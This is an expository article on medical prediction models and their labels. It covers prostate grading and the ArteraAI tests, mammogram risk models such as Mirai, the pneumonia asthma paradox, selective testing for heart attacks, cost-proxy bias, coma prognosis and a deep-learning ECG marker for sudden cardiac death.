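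Pathologists often disagree about how to grade prostate cancer. *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring* cites studies in which they gave different scores in 30% to 53% of cases. Specialists in prostate cancer agree more often, and their grades also predict outcomes better. Some of the disagreement must therefore be error, which a more consistent grader could avoid.

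### A model trained on pathologists and graded on deaths

Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, tested an AI Gleason grader. They trained its network on 112 million small patches of slide images that pathologists had labelled as pattern 3, 4, 5 or no tumour. To grade a patient, the software classifies every patch of prostate tissue on all the patient's slides (typically about 30) and calculates how much of the tumour shows each pattern.

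The researchers used patient outcomes only in the last step, when they fitted a regression to predict death from prostate cancer from the percentages of patterns 4 and 5. Pattern 3 makes up the rest. When pattern 4 was considered alone, each extra 10 percentage points multiplied the death rate by 1.48, so 30 extra points multiplied it by about 3.2.

The researchers tested the network on 2,807 men whose prostates were removed in Graz, Austria, between 1995 and 2014. For 1,517 of them, the original report included a grade. Among these men, the network's score predicted death from prostate cancer with a concordance of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the pathologists' grades, a difference of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15). When the researchers sorted the scores into five groups of the same sizes as the Grade Groups, the concordance was still 0.85, so the network's finer scale does not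 fully explain its advantage. Averaging these five groups with the pathologists' grades raised the concordance only to 0.86.

Pathologists had placed 436 men in groups 3 to 5. The network put 181 of them in its two lowest groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer during follow-up.

The network probably did better than the pathologists by applying their own categories more consistently, since nothing in its training rewarded finding other patterns. Converting its percentages directly into Grade Groups, without fitting them to deaths, gave similar results. A panel of specialists might have narrowed the gap, because the pathologists' grades came from routine reports written while the rules for Gleason grading were changing. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, since only 53 of the 1,517 men died of prostate cancer.

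### A model trained on the spread of the cancer

Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning*, trained models on patient outcomes. They used stored tissue from 5,654 men who had joined one of five randomized radiotherapy trials between 1992 and 2008. Median follow-up was 11.4 years.

The researchers first made altered copies of small patches of the tissue images and trained a network to recognise which copies came from the same patch, which required no labels. The network then summarised each patch as 128 numbers, which the researchers averaged over all of a patient's tissue. A second model combined these averages with six clinical facts to predict an outcome, such as whether the cancer would spread to distant parts of the body within five years.

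The researchers compared the models with the risk groups of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. The NCCN classifies men as low, intermediate or high risk based on the Gleason score, the extent of the tumour and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate. The table gives AUCs for 931 held-out patients.

| Outcome | NCCN risk groups | Model |
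|---|---|---|
| Distant spread within 5 years | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Distant spread within 10 years | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Rising PSA after treatment, within 5 years | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Death from prostate cancer within 10 years | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Death from any cause within 10 years | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Some of these gains come from clinical data rather than the images. The model also received the patient's age, and it used the Gleason score, PSA and tumour stage in full detail, while the risk groups reduce them to three levels. Esteva and colleagues tested versions with fewer clinical facts, but every version included the images. Testing a model with only the six clinical facts would have shown how much the images added.

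The choice of test patients is another weakness. To match earlier studies, the researchers selected a test set in which the NCCN groups had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.75 for spread within five years. The 0.72 therefore partly reflects that selection, and a different split might have given a larger or smaller gap.

The researchers acknowledged in an *Author Correction* (2023) that some of the tissue was also taken after treatment. Doctors may have taken such a sample because they suspected that the cancer had returned, which would make its existence a care-process signal. The table excludes patients with such tissue, and excluding them hardly changed the results, but the training data still included it.

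### Predicting who benefits from hormone therapy

A man at high risk does not necessarily benefit from more treatment. Doctors often add hormone therapy, which blocks testosterone, to radiotherapy for prostate cancer. It can cause hot flushes, muscle loss and weaker bones. Most men with localized prostate cancer would never develop distant spread even without hormone therapy.

Ordinary medical records don't reliably show who benefits from a treatment, because doctors choose who gets it. Suppose hormone therapy halves the risk of spread, and doctors give it to men with a 20% risk but not to men with a 10% risk. The cancer will spread in 10% of each group, and the treatment will appear useless. A randomized trial assigns treatment randomly, so the two groups start with similar risks.

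Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, adapted the tissue model to predict this benefit. They trained it on 2,024 men from two of the trials. In one trial everybody had received hormone therapy, and in the other nobody had, so this comparison was not randomized and differences between the trials could have misled the model. The test was randomized. The researchers fixed the model and applied it to a third trial, which had assigned men at random to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. (Two statisticians described as independent ran the test, but both worked for Artera, the company developing the model.)

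The model classified about a third of the men as positive, meaning likely to benefit. The table shows how many developed distant spread within 15 years.

| Group | Men | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.45–0.90) |
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |

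Among positive men, hormone therapy prevented spread in about one in ten. The therapy's effect differed significantly between positive and negative men (p = 0.01). Both groups had a similar mix of NCCN risk categories, so the model was not simply selecting men whom doctors already considered high-risk.

The evidence that men the model classed as negative can safely skip hormone therapy is weaker. The confidence interval for their absolute benefit extends to 3.7 percentage points, and slightly fewer of them died of prostate cancer with the therapy (5.3%) than without it (6.5%). The model did not significantly separate men who benefited from those who did not when the outcome was death from any cause, but that is a hard test because 78% of the deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer.

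### Approval and guidelines for the prostate test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorized a version of the test called ArteraAI Prostate on July 31, 2025. It estimates a man's ten-year risk of distant spread and of death from prostate cancer, but the authorization does not cover predicting the benefit of hormone therapy. According to the FDA's summary, this version uses only the slide images, and its developers trained it on 1,133 cases of spread and 931 deaths. Expert judgment still affects the input, because a pathologist selects the slide with the highest Gleason score.

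In a study of 886 patients, the cancer spread within ten years in 28.1% of those in the high-risk category and 3.3% of those in the low-risk category. In the low-risk category, it spread in 9.0% of Black patients and 2.9% of others, but only 72 Black patients took part in the study, so this difference may be partly due to chance.

The NCCN added the test to its guidelines in 2024, before the FDA authorized it. Urology Times (2024) reported that the guidelines recommended adding short-term hormone therapy for intermediate-risk men with a positive result. The test is also in the 2026 guidelines, according to UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by the Harvard radiation oncologist Jason Efstathiou. He warned that the archived trials used older radiotherapy doses, and that findings from later analyses of old trials are only hypotheses until researchers test them prospectively.

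CancerNetwork's *ArteraAI Pathology Test Launches for Personalizing Prostate Cancer Therapy* (2026) reports that the model has since predicted recurrence and spread better than the NCCN risk groups in a British trial. Because 97% of the men in that trial received hormone therapy, the trial could not test whether the model predicts who benefits from it. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls such models "promising but not yet fully deployment-ready". In August 2026, Artera enrolled the first patient in a registry to study how useful the test is in practice (Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026)).

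### Mammograms labelled with later cancers

Radiologists cannot label a mammogram with a cancer that has not yet appeared, so developers of risk models take labels from later diagnoses. The best-known model is Mirai, which Adam Yala and colleagues published in 2021. They trained it on 210,819 examinations from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*.

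Mirai predicts the risk of a cancer diagnosis within one, two, three, four and five years, so each mammogram can supply five labels. If a woman's cancer was diagnosed two and a half years after her mammogram, the first two labels are negative and the other three are positive. If she was healthy when follow-up ended after three years, only the first three labels are known. The model combines the four standard X-ray views and can work without a record of the woman's risk factors. Its last layer starts with a base risk and adds a non-negative amount for each further year, so the five-year risk cannot be lower than the one-year risk.

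The usual alternatives are formulas such as Tyrer-Cuzick and Gail, which calculate risk from facts such as age and family history. In a test of an earlier image model by Yala's group, the model had an AUC of 0.68 and Tyrer-Cuzick 0.62. But a simple regression that the researchers fitted to standard risk factors reached 0.67. Most of the image model's lead over Tyrer-Cuzick may therefore come from fitting to local patients rather than from the mammograms. Combining the images with the risk factors gave 0.70, so the images added some information.

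Mirai itself did better, with concordances of 0.76 to 0.81 in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. A similar model performed about as well as Mirai and far better than the Tyrer-Cuzick (AUC 0.57) and Gail (0.52) risk models in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*.

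That model's AUC was 0.90 for cancer within one year but 0.78 within four. A tumour diagnosed within a year was probably already present at the time of the mammogram, and may have been visible on it. Part of the model's advantage over a questionnaire therefore comes from detecting existing cancers, which is useful but different from predicting which healthy women will develop cancer later.

### Mirai in other hospitals

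Yala and colleagues tested Mirai again in 2022 on 128,793 mammograms from 62,185 patients at seven sites in five countries. The model performed similarly in Black and white patients, according to *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk*.

Mirai did less well in Mexico, where *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a concordance of 0.63. On mammograms from one manufacturer's machines, the concordance was 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the confidence interval (0.4 to 0.7) is too wide to conclude that the machines were the cause. Women above the study's high-risk threshold still developed cancer at nearly three times the rate of the others.

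In 2025, the FDA authorized Clairity Breast, which estimates five-year risk from a screening mammogram. (ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA (2026) cleared in May 2026, analyzes tissue from tumours already diagnosed.) Hospitals could offer extra scans to women with high risk scores and screen those with low scores less often. Screening less often is riskier, and according to the review of personalized screening, evidence on fast-growing cancers and those that appear between screenings is still developing.

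### Cancers that nobody looked for

Unlike deaths, cancers enter the records only if someone finds them, which weakens them as labels. For breast cancer, a radiologist sees something suspicious, a doctor takes a biopsy and a pathologist confirms the tumour. If nobody suspects a tumour, the woman is recorded as healthy even if she has one. This problem is called selective labels, because outcomes are recorded only for people whom someone chose to test.

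Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 60 of them have a tumour at the time. Radiologists suspect 48 of the tumours, and biopsies confirm them. If the labels come only from those biopsies, the other 12 women count as healthy, and a model that correctly flags them is marked as having raised 12 false alarms. Although a biopsy is more reliable than a radiologist's opinion, the labels still depend on which women the radiologists chose to biopsy.

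Following the women for five years corrects most of these labels. Perhaps 10 of the 12 missed tumours cause a lump or show up at a later screening, and the model then gets credit for finding them. The other two may grow too slowly for anyone to notice, or the women may move away, so those two women are still labelled healthy.

Longer follow-up also changes what the label means. If another 140 women develop new tumours during the five years, the label covers 198 women, only 58 of whom had cancer on the day of the mammogram, so a model can no longer get a high score just by finding existing tumours.

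Unequal testing remains a problem however long the follow-up. Suppose 3% of the women in each of two groups develop a tumour within five years. One group attends every screening, and doctors find 90% of its tumours. The other rarely attends, and doctors find 60%. The recorded cancer rates are 2.7% and 1.8%, so a model that identifies only which group a woman belongs to will appear to predict cancer.

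Cancers that appear between screenings are a useful check because they are usually found through symptoms rather than a radiologist's suspicion. *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction* describes a British model with an AUC of only 0.62 that predicted these cancers better than those found at screening. A model that had mainly learned what makes radiologists suspicious would probably do the opposite.

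The prostate labels depend less on suspicion, but they still have the problem to some degree. Doctors find distant spread with scans, and the most sensitive modern scans were hardly in use during follow-up in the radiotherapy trials. Some men recorded as free of spread would probably be labeled differently today. Death from prostate cancer is much rarer than spread and harder to miss, although someone still has to decide the cause of death. After a median of 13 years, only 134 of the 2,807 men in Graz had died of prostate cancer.

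## Outcomes already changed by testing and treatment

Treatment changes patients' outcomes, so a model trained on hospital records learns how patients fared under the care they received, which can differ greatly from how they would have fared without it. Treatment differs from care-process signals, such as the use of a portable scanner, which can predict an outcome without affecting it.

Suppose 1,000 patients in group A each have a 30% risk of death without intensive care, and 1,000 patients in group B each have a 15% risk. Doctors know group A is in more danger, so they give everyone in it intensive care, which cuts the risk to 9%. Group B gets ordinary care. The records then show 90 deaths in group A and 150 in group B, and a model trained on them rates group A as safer. If the hospital relied on that rating and stopped giving group A intensive care, 300 of those patients would die instead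 of 90.

Held-out data from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake. This model's AUC is 0.57, while a model that correctly ranked patients by their untreated risk would score 0.43, worse than guessing.

The effect depends on how many people get the treatment:

recorded risk = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

Here, s is the share of the group that doctors treat, r₁ is the risk with treatment and r₀ is the risk without it. The formula assumes doctors do not favour sicker or healthier patients within the group. Group A's recorded risk falls below group B's 15% once more than 71% of group A gets intensive care. If fewer do, the model ranks the groups correctly but still understates the danger to group A. Defibrillators have a similar effect on records of sudden death, because they prevent some of the deaths a model is meant to predict.

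### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A project in the mid-1990s ran into this problem when it tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. They may also have reached care sooner, as Caruana suggested in a talk abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

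Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers considered them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps one for pregnant women.

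Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The model adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so doctors can inspect every score. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It again gave asthma a protective score, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with these other conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care. They propose deleting such scores or redrawing them by hand.

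This repair depends on expert judgment. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but a real discovery might also contradict what doctors know. If few asthma patients went without intensive care, the records also cannot show how large the corrected risk should be.

Caruana's talk slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), describe the uncorrected model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without admission.

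### Heart-attack tests and missing results

The pneumonia records contained an outcome for every patient, but doctors test only some patients for a heart attack, so most have no recorded result. This selective-labels problem also affects breast-cancer records.

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022) used data from 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked American hospital to examine whether doctors were testing the right patients for a new blockage in the arteries of the heart. Doctors ordered a test after 2.9% of visits, either a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then had surgery or received a stent, a tube that holds an artery open. By this measure,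 14.6% of tested patients were positive.

One model predicted whether a patient would test positive from up to 16,405 facts about the patient, all available at the start of the visit. Among patients whom doctors had tested and who were not used in training, the share with a positive result rose from 1% in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest.

Over-testing is easier to establish than under-testing because tested patients have results. Testing cost a seemingly reasonable $89,714 per year of life saved on average, but about $1.35 million in the lowest-risk fifth of patients and $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. At a limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, doctors could have skipped 62% of the tests. These cost estimates depend on an assumption, drawn from trials, that a stent removes a quarter of the harm from a blockage.

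Under-testing is harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group, but they could see things that were not in the model's data, such as how a patient looked. If the model's predictions were right for the untested high-risk patients, testing them would have produced 2,738 positive results in the held-out data, about ten times the 266 that doctors found. The researchers considered this implausible, and when they added ECGs to the model for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors had evidently used the ECGs to decide whom not to test, so a model trained only on tested patients overstated the risk for the others.

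Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks diagnosed late. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such events exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% in the highest-risk tenth of the scale and 6.8% in the next. (These two groups together contained fewer than 1% of untested patients.)

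If doctors had recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment, they would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had one of these events, still more than twice the threshold. This is good evidence that doctors had overlooked the risk in some patients.

### Differences between shifts

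Events after the visit show that these patients were in danger, but not that testing would have helped them. To find out whether it would have, the researchers compared shifts of emergency staff that test more with shifts that test less. A patient's arrival time determines which shift they meet, so the comparison resembles a small experiment. For each patient, the researchers measured the shift's tendency to test by its testing rate for all its other patients, and they adjusted for hour, day, time of year and predicted risk.

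Across all patients, arriving on a shift that tested more made no significant difference to health. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, those who arrived on the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year than those on the shifts that tested least, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

The result assumes that patients on different shifts were equally ill to begin with and that shifts affected long-term health only through testing. Patients on different shifts did not differ significantly in age, sex, race or income, and their predicted risk differed only very slightly. The lack of an effect in low-risk patients suggests that high-testing shifts did not simply give everyone better care.

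Shifts that tested more may still have given high-risk patients better care in other ways, and the size of the effect is a reason to suspect this. In one example from the study, the highest-testing tenth of shifts tested 19.9% of high-risk patients and the lowest-testing tenth tested 16.8%. For that 3.1-point gap to explain the difference in deaths, nearly every extra test would have had to save a life. The true gap is probably larger, because a shift's testing rate for other patients is only a rough measure of its tendency to test, but the estimated effect still looks high.

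The amount of under-testing is also uncertain. Depending on which patients they assumed would benefit, the researchers estimated that doctors should add between 16% and 99.5% as many tests as they already do. In national data from Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, they found both mistakes again but could not repeat the comparison of shifts.

The study also suggests why doctors make these errors. The model that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors weighted the 49 fairly well but seemed to neglect many weaker signs that together mattered. They also tested too many patients with chest pain, the best-known symptom of a heart attack.

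### Cost in place of illness

An outcome recorded for every patient can still be the wrong one to use. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan studied a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for a programme offering extra nurses and appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was its proxy outcome, a recorded quantity used in place of the one people care about.

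The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination. The algorithm's accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were, and grading it on cost could not reveal this.

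Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
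| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The paper's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones, based on the illnesses patients turned out to have. A working algorithm has to predict those illnesses, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

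Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions but hardly corrected the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the label to a combination of predicted health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

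Like cancers, chronic illnesses often go unrecorded in people who rarely see a doctor, so the new label may still understate their needs. The hospitals also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, but neither cost nor illness measures that benefit.

### Prognosis after coma

Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts following a cardiac arrest. If doctors see no chance of recovery, most families agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The recorded death then appears to confirm the prognosis.

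Suppose 10% of patients with a certain brain-scan result would wake up if treatment continued, but doctors believe none would and withdraw life support from all of them. The recorded recovery rate is then zero. A model trained on these records will predict that no patient with that result will recover, and every new case at that hospital will seem to confirm the prediction.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 patients at one American hospital. For 1,431 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, in some cases perhaps after doctors had withheld treatment. Half of the withdrawals for poor prognosis took place within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of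 the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

The researchers asked 38 international experts to estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Three or four experts reviewed each case together, including its brain scans and recordings, and then answered separately. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. All the experts reviewing a case did so in only 15.9% of cases, and in 47.9% they disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%.

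The 63.8% is easy to overinterpret because a larger panel is more likely to include an optimist. At least one expert saw a chance of 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, but the experts agreed on this for only 18 patients. They also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

### Ten models that disagree about the same patients

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) compared ten ways of handling the missing outcomes when training a model. Some used only hospital records, and others used the experts' estimates. The models performed similarly on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients whose outcomes were unknown, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance of more than 10%. A family's decision could therefore depend on which method the developer chose, and testing on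 known outcomes would not show which method was right.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) analyzed 2,497 patients from the same hospital registry. Of the 1,068 with known outcomes, 726 (68%) recovered. The overall recovery rate with continued treatment would have been 29% if none of the other 1,429 could have recovered, and 86% if all of them could have. The hospital's outcome data alone cannot narrow this range.

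Shen and colleagues used the experts' estimates to fill the gap. They converted each expert's answer to a probability, usually the top of the range the expert had chosen, and averaged the answers for each patient. Three answers of "no chance", "up to 1%" and "1% to 5%" become (0 + 1 + 5)/3, or 2%. Training then reduced this loss:

L = L_known + λ L_expert

L_known penalises wrong predictions for patients with known outcomes. L_expert is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the experts' average for the other patients. λ sets how much weight the experts get. A second setting gave extra weight to patients known to have had bad outcomes.

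The researchers graded the predictions separately for each group of patients. For patients with known outcomes, they used AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not), so lower is better. For patients with unknown outcomes, they measured how far the predictions were, on average, from the experts' estimates.

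| Training of the network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three networks rank patients with known outcomes equally well, so comparing their AUCs would give no reason to prefer one. But for the other patients, whose doctors had limited their treatment, the network trained only on known outcomes predicted far higher chances of recovery than the experts did. Most of the patients it was trained on had recovered, and the patients with limited treatment were generally much sicker.

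Agreement with the experts came with much less accurate predictions of known outcomes. Predicting a 68% chance of recovery for every patient with a known outcome would give a Brier score of 0.22, which is better than the score of either network that used the experts' estimates. Much of the lost accuracy may come from the second setting, which at its strongest counted each known bad outcome 32 times as much as a recovery, as if only 6% of patients had recovered. Shen and colleagues also found that the network with this strongest setting gave low probabilities to nearly everyone, including patients for whom all the experts saw some chance. Because most of the experts' estimates were very low, a model can come close to them on average without learning which patients had a better chance.

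These estimates are expert labels, so the ceiling on agreement with experts applies again. Shen and colleagues do not treat the estimates as the truth, and they say developers should choose openly between the two kinds of accuracy.

### The assumptions behind each remedy

A randomized trial gives the most direct evidence about untreated risk, but applying its results to other patients assumes that they resemble those in the trial. Trials of stents, for example, enrolled only people who had tested positive and had no known reason to avoid the procedure. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomizing care just to collect better training data is usually unethical. Trials also don't solve the coma problem, since doctors may withdraw life support from patients in every group.

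Using natural variation in care avoids the ethical problem, but researchers must assume that the variation is unrelated to how ill patients are and affects them only through the treatment in question. It also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would test. Some researchers have studied coma in places where law or custom prevents the withdrawal of life support. Elmer and colleagues warn that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

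A causal model specifies which variables affect which others. For example, it might include a doctor's impression of a patient influencing both testing and treatment. Kusner and Loftus, in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), explain that several causal models can fit the same data, so researchers also need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. They recommend stating any assumptions about unrecorded variables and checking how much the conclusions change without those assumptions.

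One common correction weights the patients who have results to represent those who don't. If doctors tested 20 of 100 similar patients and found 5 blockages, each tested patient counts five times, and the estimate for all 100 is 25 blockages. This assumes that nothing outside the records influenced both which patients doctors tested and the patients' risk. The ECGs in the heart-attack study showed that this assumption was false. Reweighting also fails when some kinds of patient never have a result, as with the mammograms, or if doctors withdraw life support from everyone with a certain brain-scan finding.

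Expert estimates can cover such patients, but they assume that experts can judge what would have happened. Doctors learned what to expect after a cardiac arrest partly from patients who were taken off life support, so experts may share the pessimism their estimates are meant to correct. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that better ways of filling in the missing outcomes cannot solve the problem. They recommend building models to predict something else that doctors can observe and would still find useful.

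## Sudden cardiac death predicted from ECGs and death certificates

When someone dies suddenly at home, nobody sees the heart's rhythm, so the death certificate may give the wrong cause. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network on Swedish death certificates despite this problem. They then used other records from Sweden, the United States and Taiwan to test whether it had learned to predict sudden cardiac death.

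### Why the usual marker misses most deaths

An implanted defibrillator can prevent sudden death by detecting and stopping ventricular tachycardia or ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main pumping chambers beat too fast or quiver and no longer move enough blood. Only about 10% of people survive a sudden cardiac arrest, according to UW Medicine's *AI models comb patient data to predict cardiac-arrest risk* (2026), so doctors need to find patients before an arrest. But the surgery carries risks, and Obermeyer (2025) put its cost at up to $50,000 per patient in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, testimony to a US congressional committee.

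Doctors choose patients for defibrillators mainly by the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's left pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. They measure it with ultrasound, and 35% or less counts as reduced. The fraction reflects how strongly the heart pumps, but a heart that pumps well can still develop a fatal rhythm. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a 75-year-old woman with ventricular tachycardia, a normal ejection fraction and clear coronary arteries. She died suddenly while waiting for a defibrillator. Their model would have flagged an ECG from a routine visit four months before she first came to hospital with symptoms.

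Many people who die suddenly have never had the ultrasound. In the Swedish test data, doctors had measured the ejection fraction of 43.9% of the people who died suddenly, and 36.4% of those measurements were low. Therefore, only 16% of them had a known low ejection fraction (0.439 × 0.364).

About two-thirds of the defibrillators that doctors implant for a reduced ejection fraction never deliver a life-saving shock. Some of this waste is unavoidable. The Swedish patients with a reduced ejection fraction had a 4.6% risk of sudden death per year. At that rate, 69% would not die suddenly within eight years (0.954⁸).

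### The Swedish data

The data include all 441,614 ECGs that a public health system in the Swedish region of Halland recorded from 2010 to 2016, except those of 12 patients who opted out of research. The study's training and test sets together contain 126,638 patients, although Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* gives roughly 180,000. Obermeyer told the committee that building the data for this research took ten years, and that the work was quicker and easier in Sweden than in the United States.

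The researchers linked the ECGs to death certificates and health records. They counted a death as sudden and cardiac if the certificate gave a heart-related or ill-defined cause and the person died outside hospital or within 24 hours of admission. They labeled each ECG by whether such a death followed within a year.

The death certificates ended in 2016, which could have caused the problem seen with mammograms, where recent examinations were included in the test only if the woman developed cancer. Obermeyer and colleagues mostly avoided this by using later health records to confirm that patients were still alive, and had to exclude only about 5% of the ECGs in the test data.

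### One network, three training tasks

The network was a ResNet, like the one in the knee-pain study, but with 64 layers. "There's nothing interesting about it," Obermeyer told Scientific American, adding that the interesting part was the data. Each input was a ten-second ECG from 12 angles, with 500 measurements a second from each angle, or 60,000 numbers in all.

The researchers trained it on three tasks, each with a different group of patients:

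1. For all patients, predict sudden cardiac death over several periods, along with other outcomes.
2. For patients who died within a year of the ECG, predict whether the death was sudden and cardiac or had another cause.
3. For patients with an ultrasound, predict whether the ejection fraction was reduced.

A network can do well at the first task by recognising people who are likely to die of any cause. The second task counters this because it includes only people who died. The third task provides more examples of heart disease, since a reduced ejection fraction is about four times as common in the data as sudden death. The researchers used logistic regression to calibrate the predictions to the one-year risk of sudden death in patients under 80.

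### The data lockbox

Before any analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues set aside a random 40% of patients in what they call a lockbox. They trained the first version of the model on 30% of patients, tested it on another 30%, and submitted those results to *Nature*. Once the journal had provisionally accepted the paper, they retrained the model on the combined 60%, froze it and applied it to the lockbox.

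Researchers who repeatedly reuse the same test data, for example to answer referees, can end up adjusting a model to the quirks of those patients. The lockbox rules this out. The AUC rose from 0.837 in the first version to 0.872 in the lockbox (95% confidence interval 0.843 to 0.899), and an overfitted model would probably have done worse. But the lockbox patients came from the same region and years as the others, so any care-process signal in the training data would help the model there too.

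The main test used 113,072 ECGs from 35,417 patients who were under 80 and had no defibrillator. If people with defibrillators had been included, a correct prediction would have counted as a false alarm whenever the device prevented the death. The age limit removed only a quarter of the ECGs but about three-quarters of the sudden deaths. The researchers set it because older patients probably benefit less from a defibrillator, and they report similar performance when they include all ages.

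### The high-risk group

The researchers used six major trials of defibrillators to decide how many patients to call high-risk. In the median trial, 4.9% of the patients without a device died suddenly each year. The researchers chose the largest group whose rate was above 4.9% even at the lower end of its confidence interval, which was the top 2.2% of ECGs.

| Group | Share of ECGs | Sudden cardiac death within a year |
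|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100% | 0.6% |
| Reduced ejection fraction | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| High-risk by the model | 2.2% | 7.0% |
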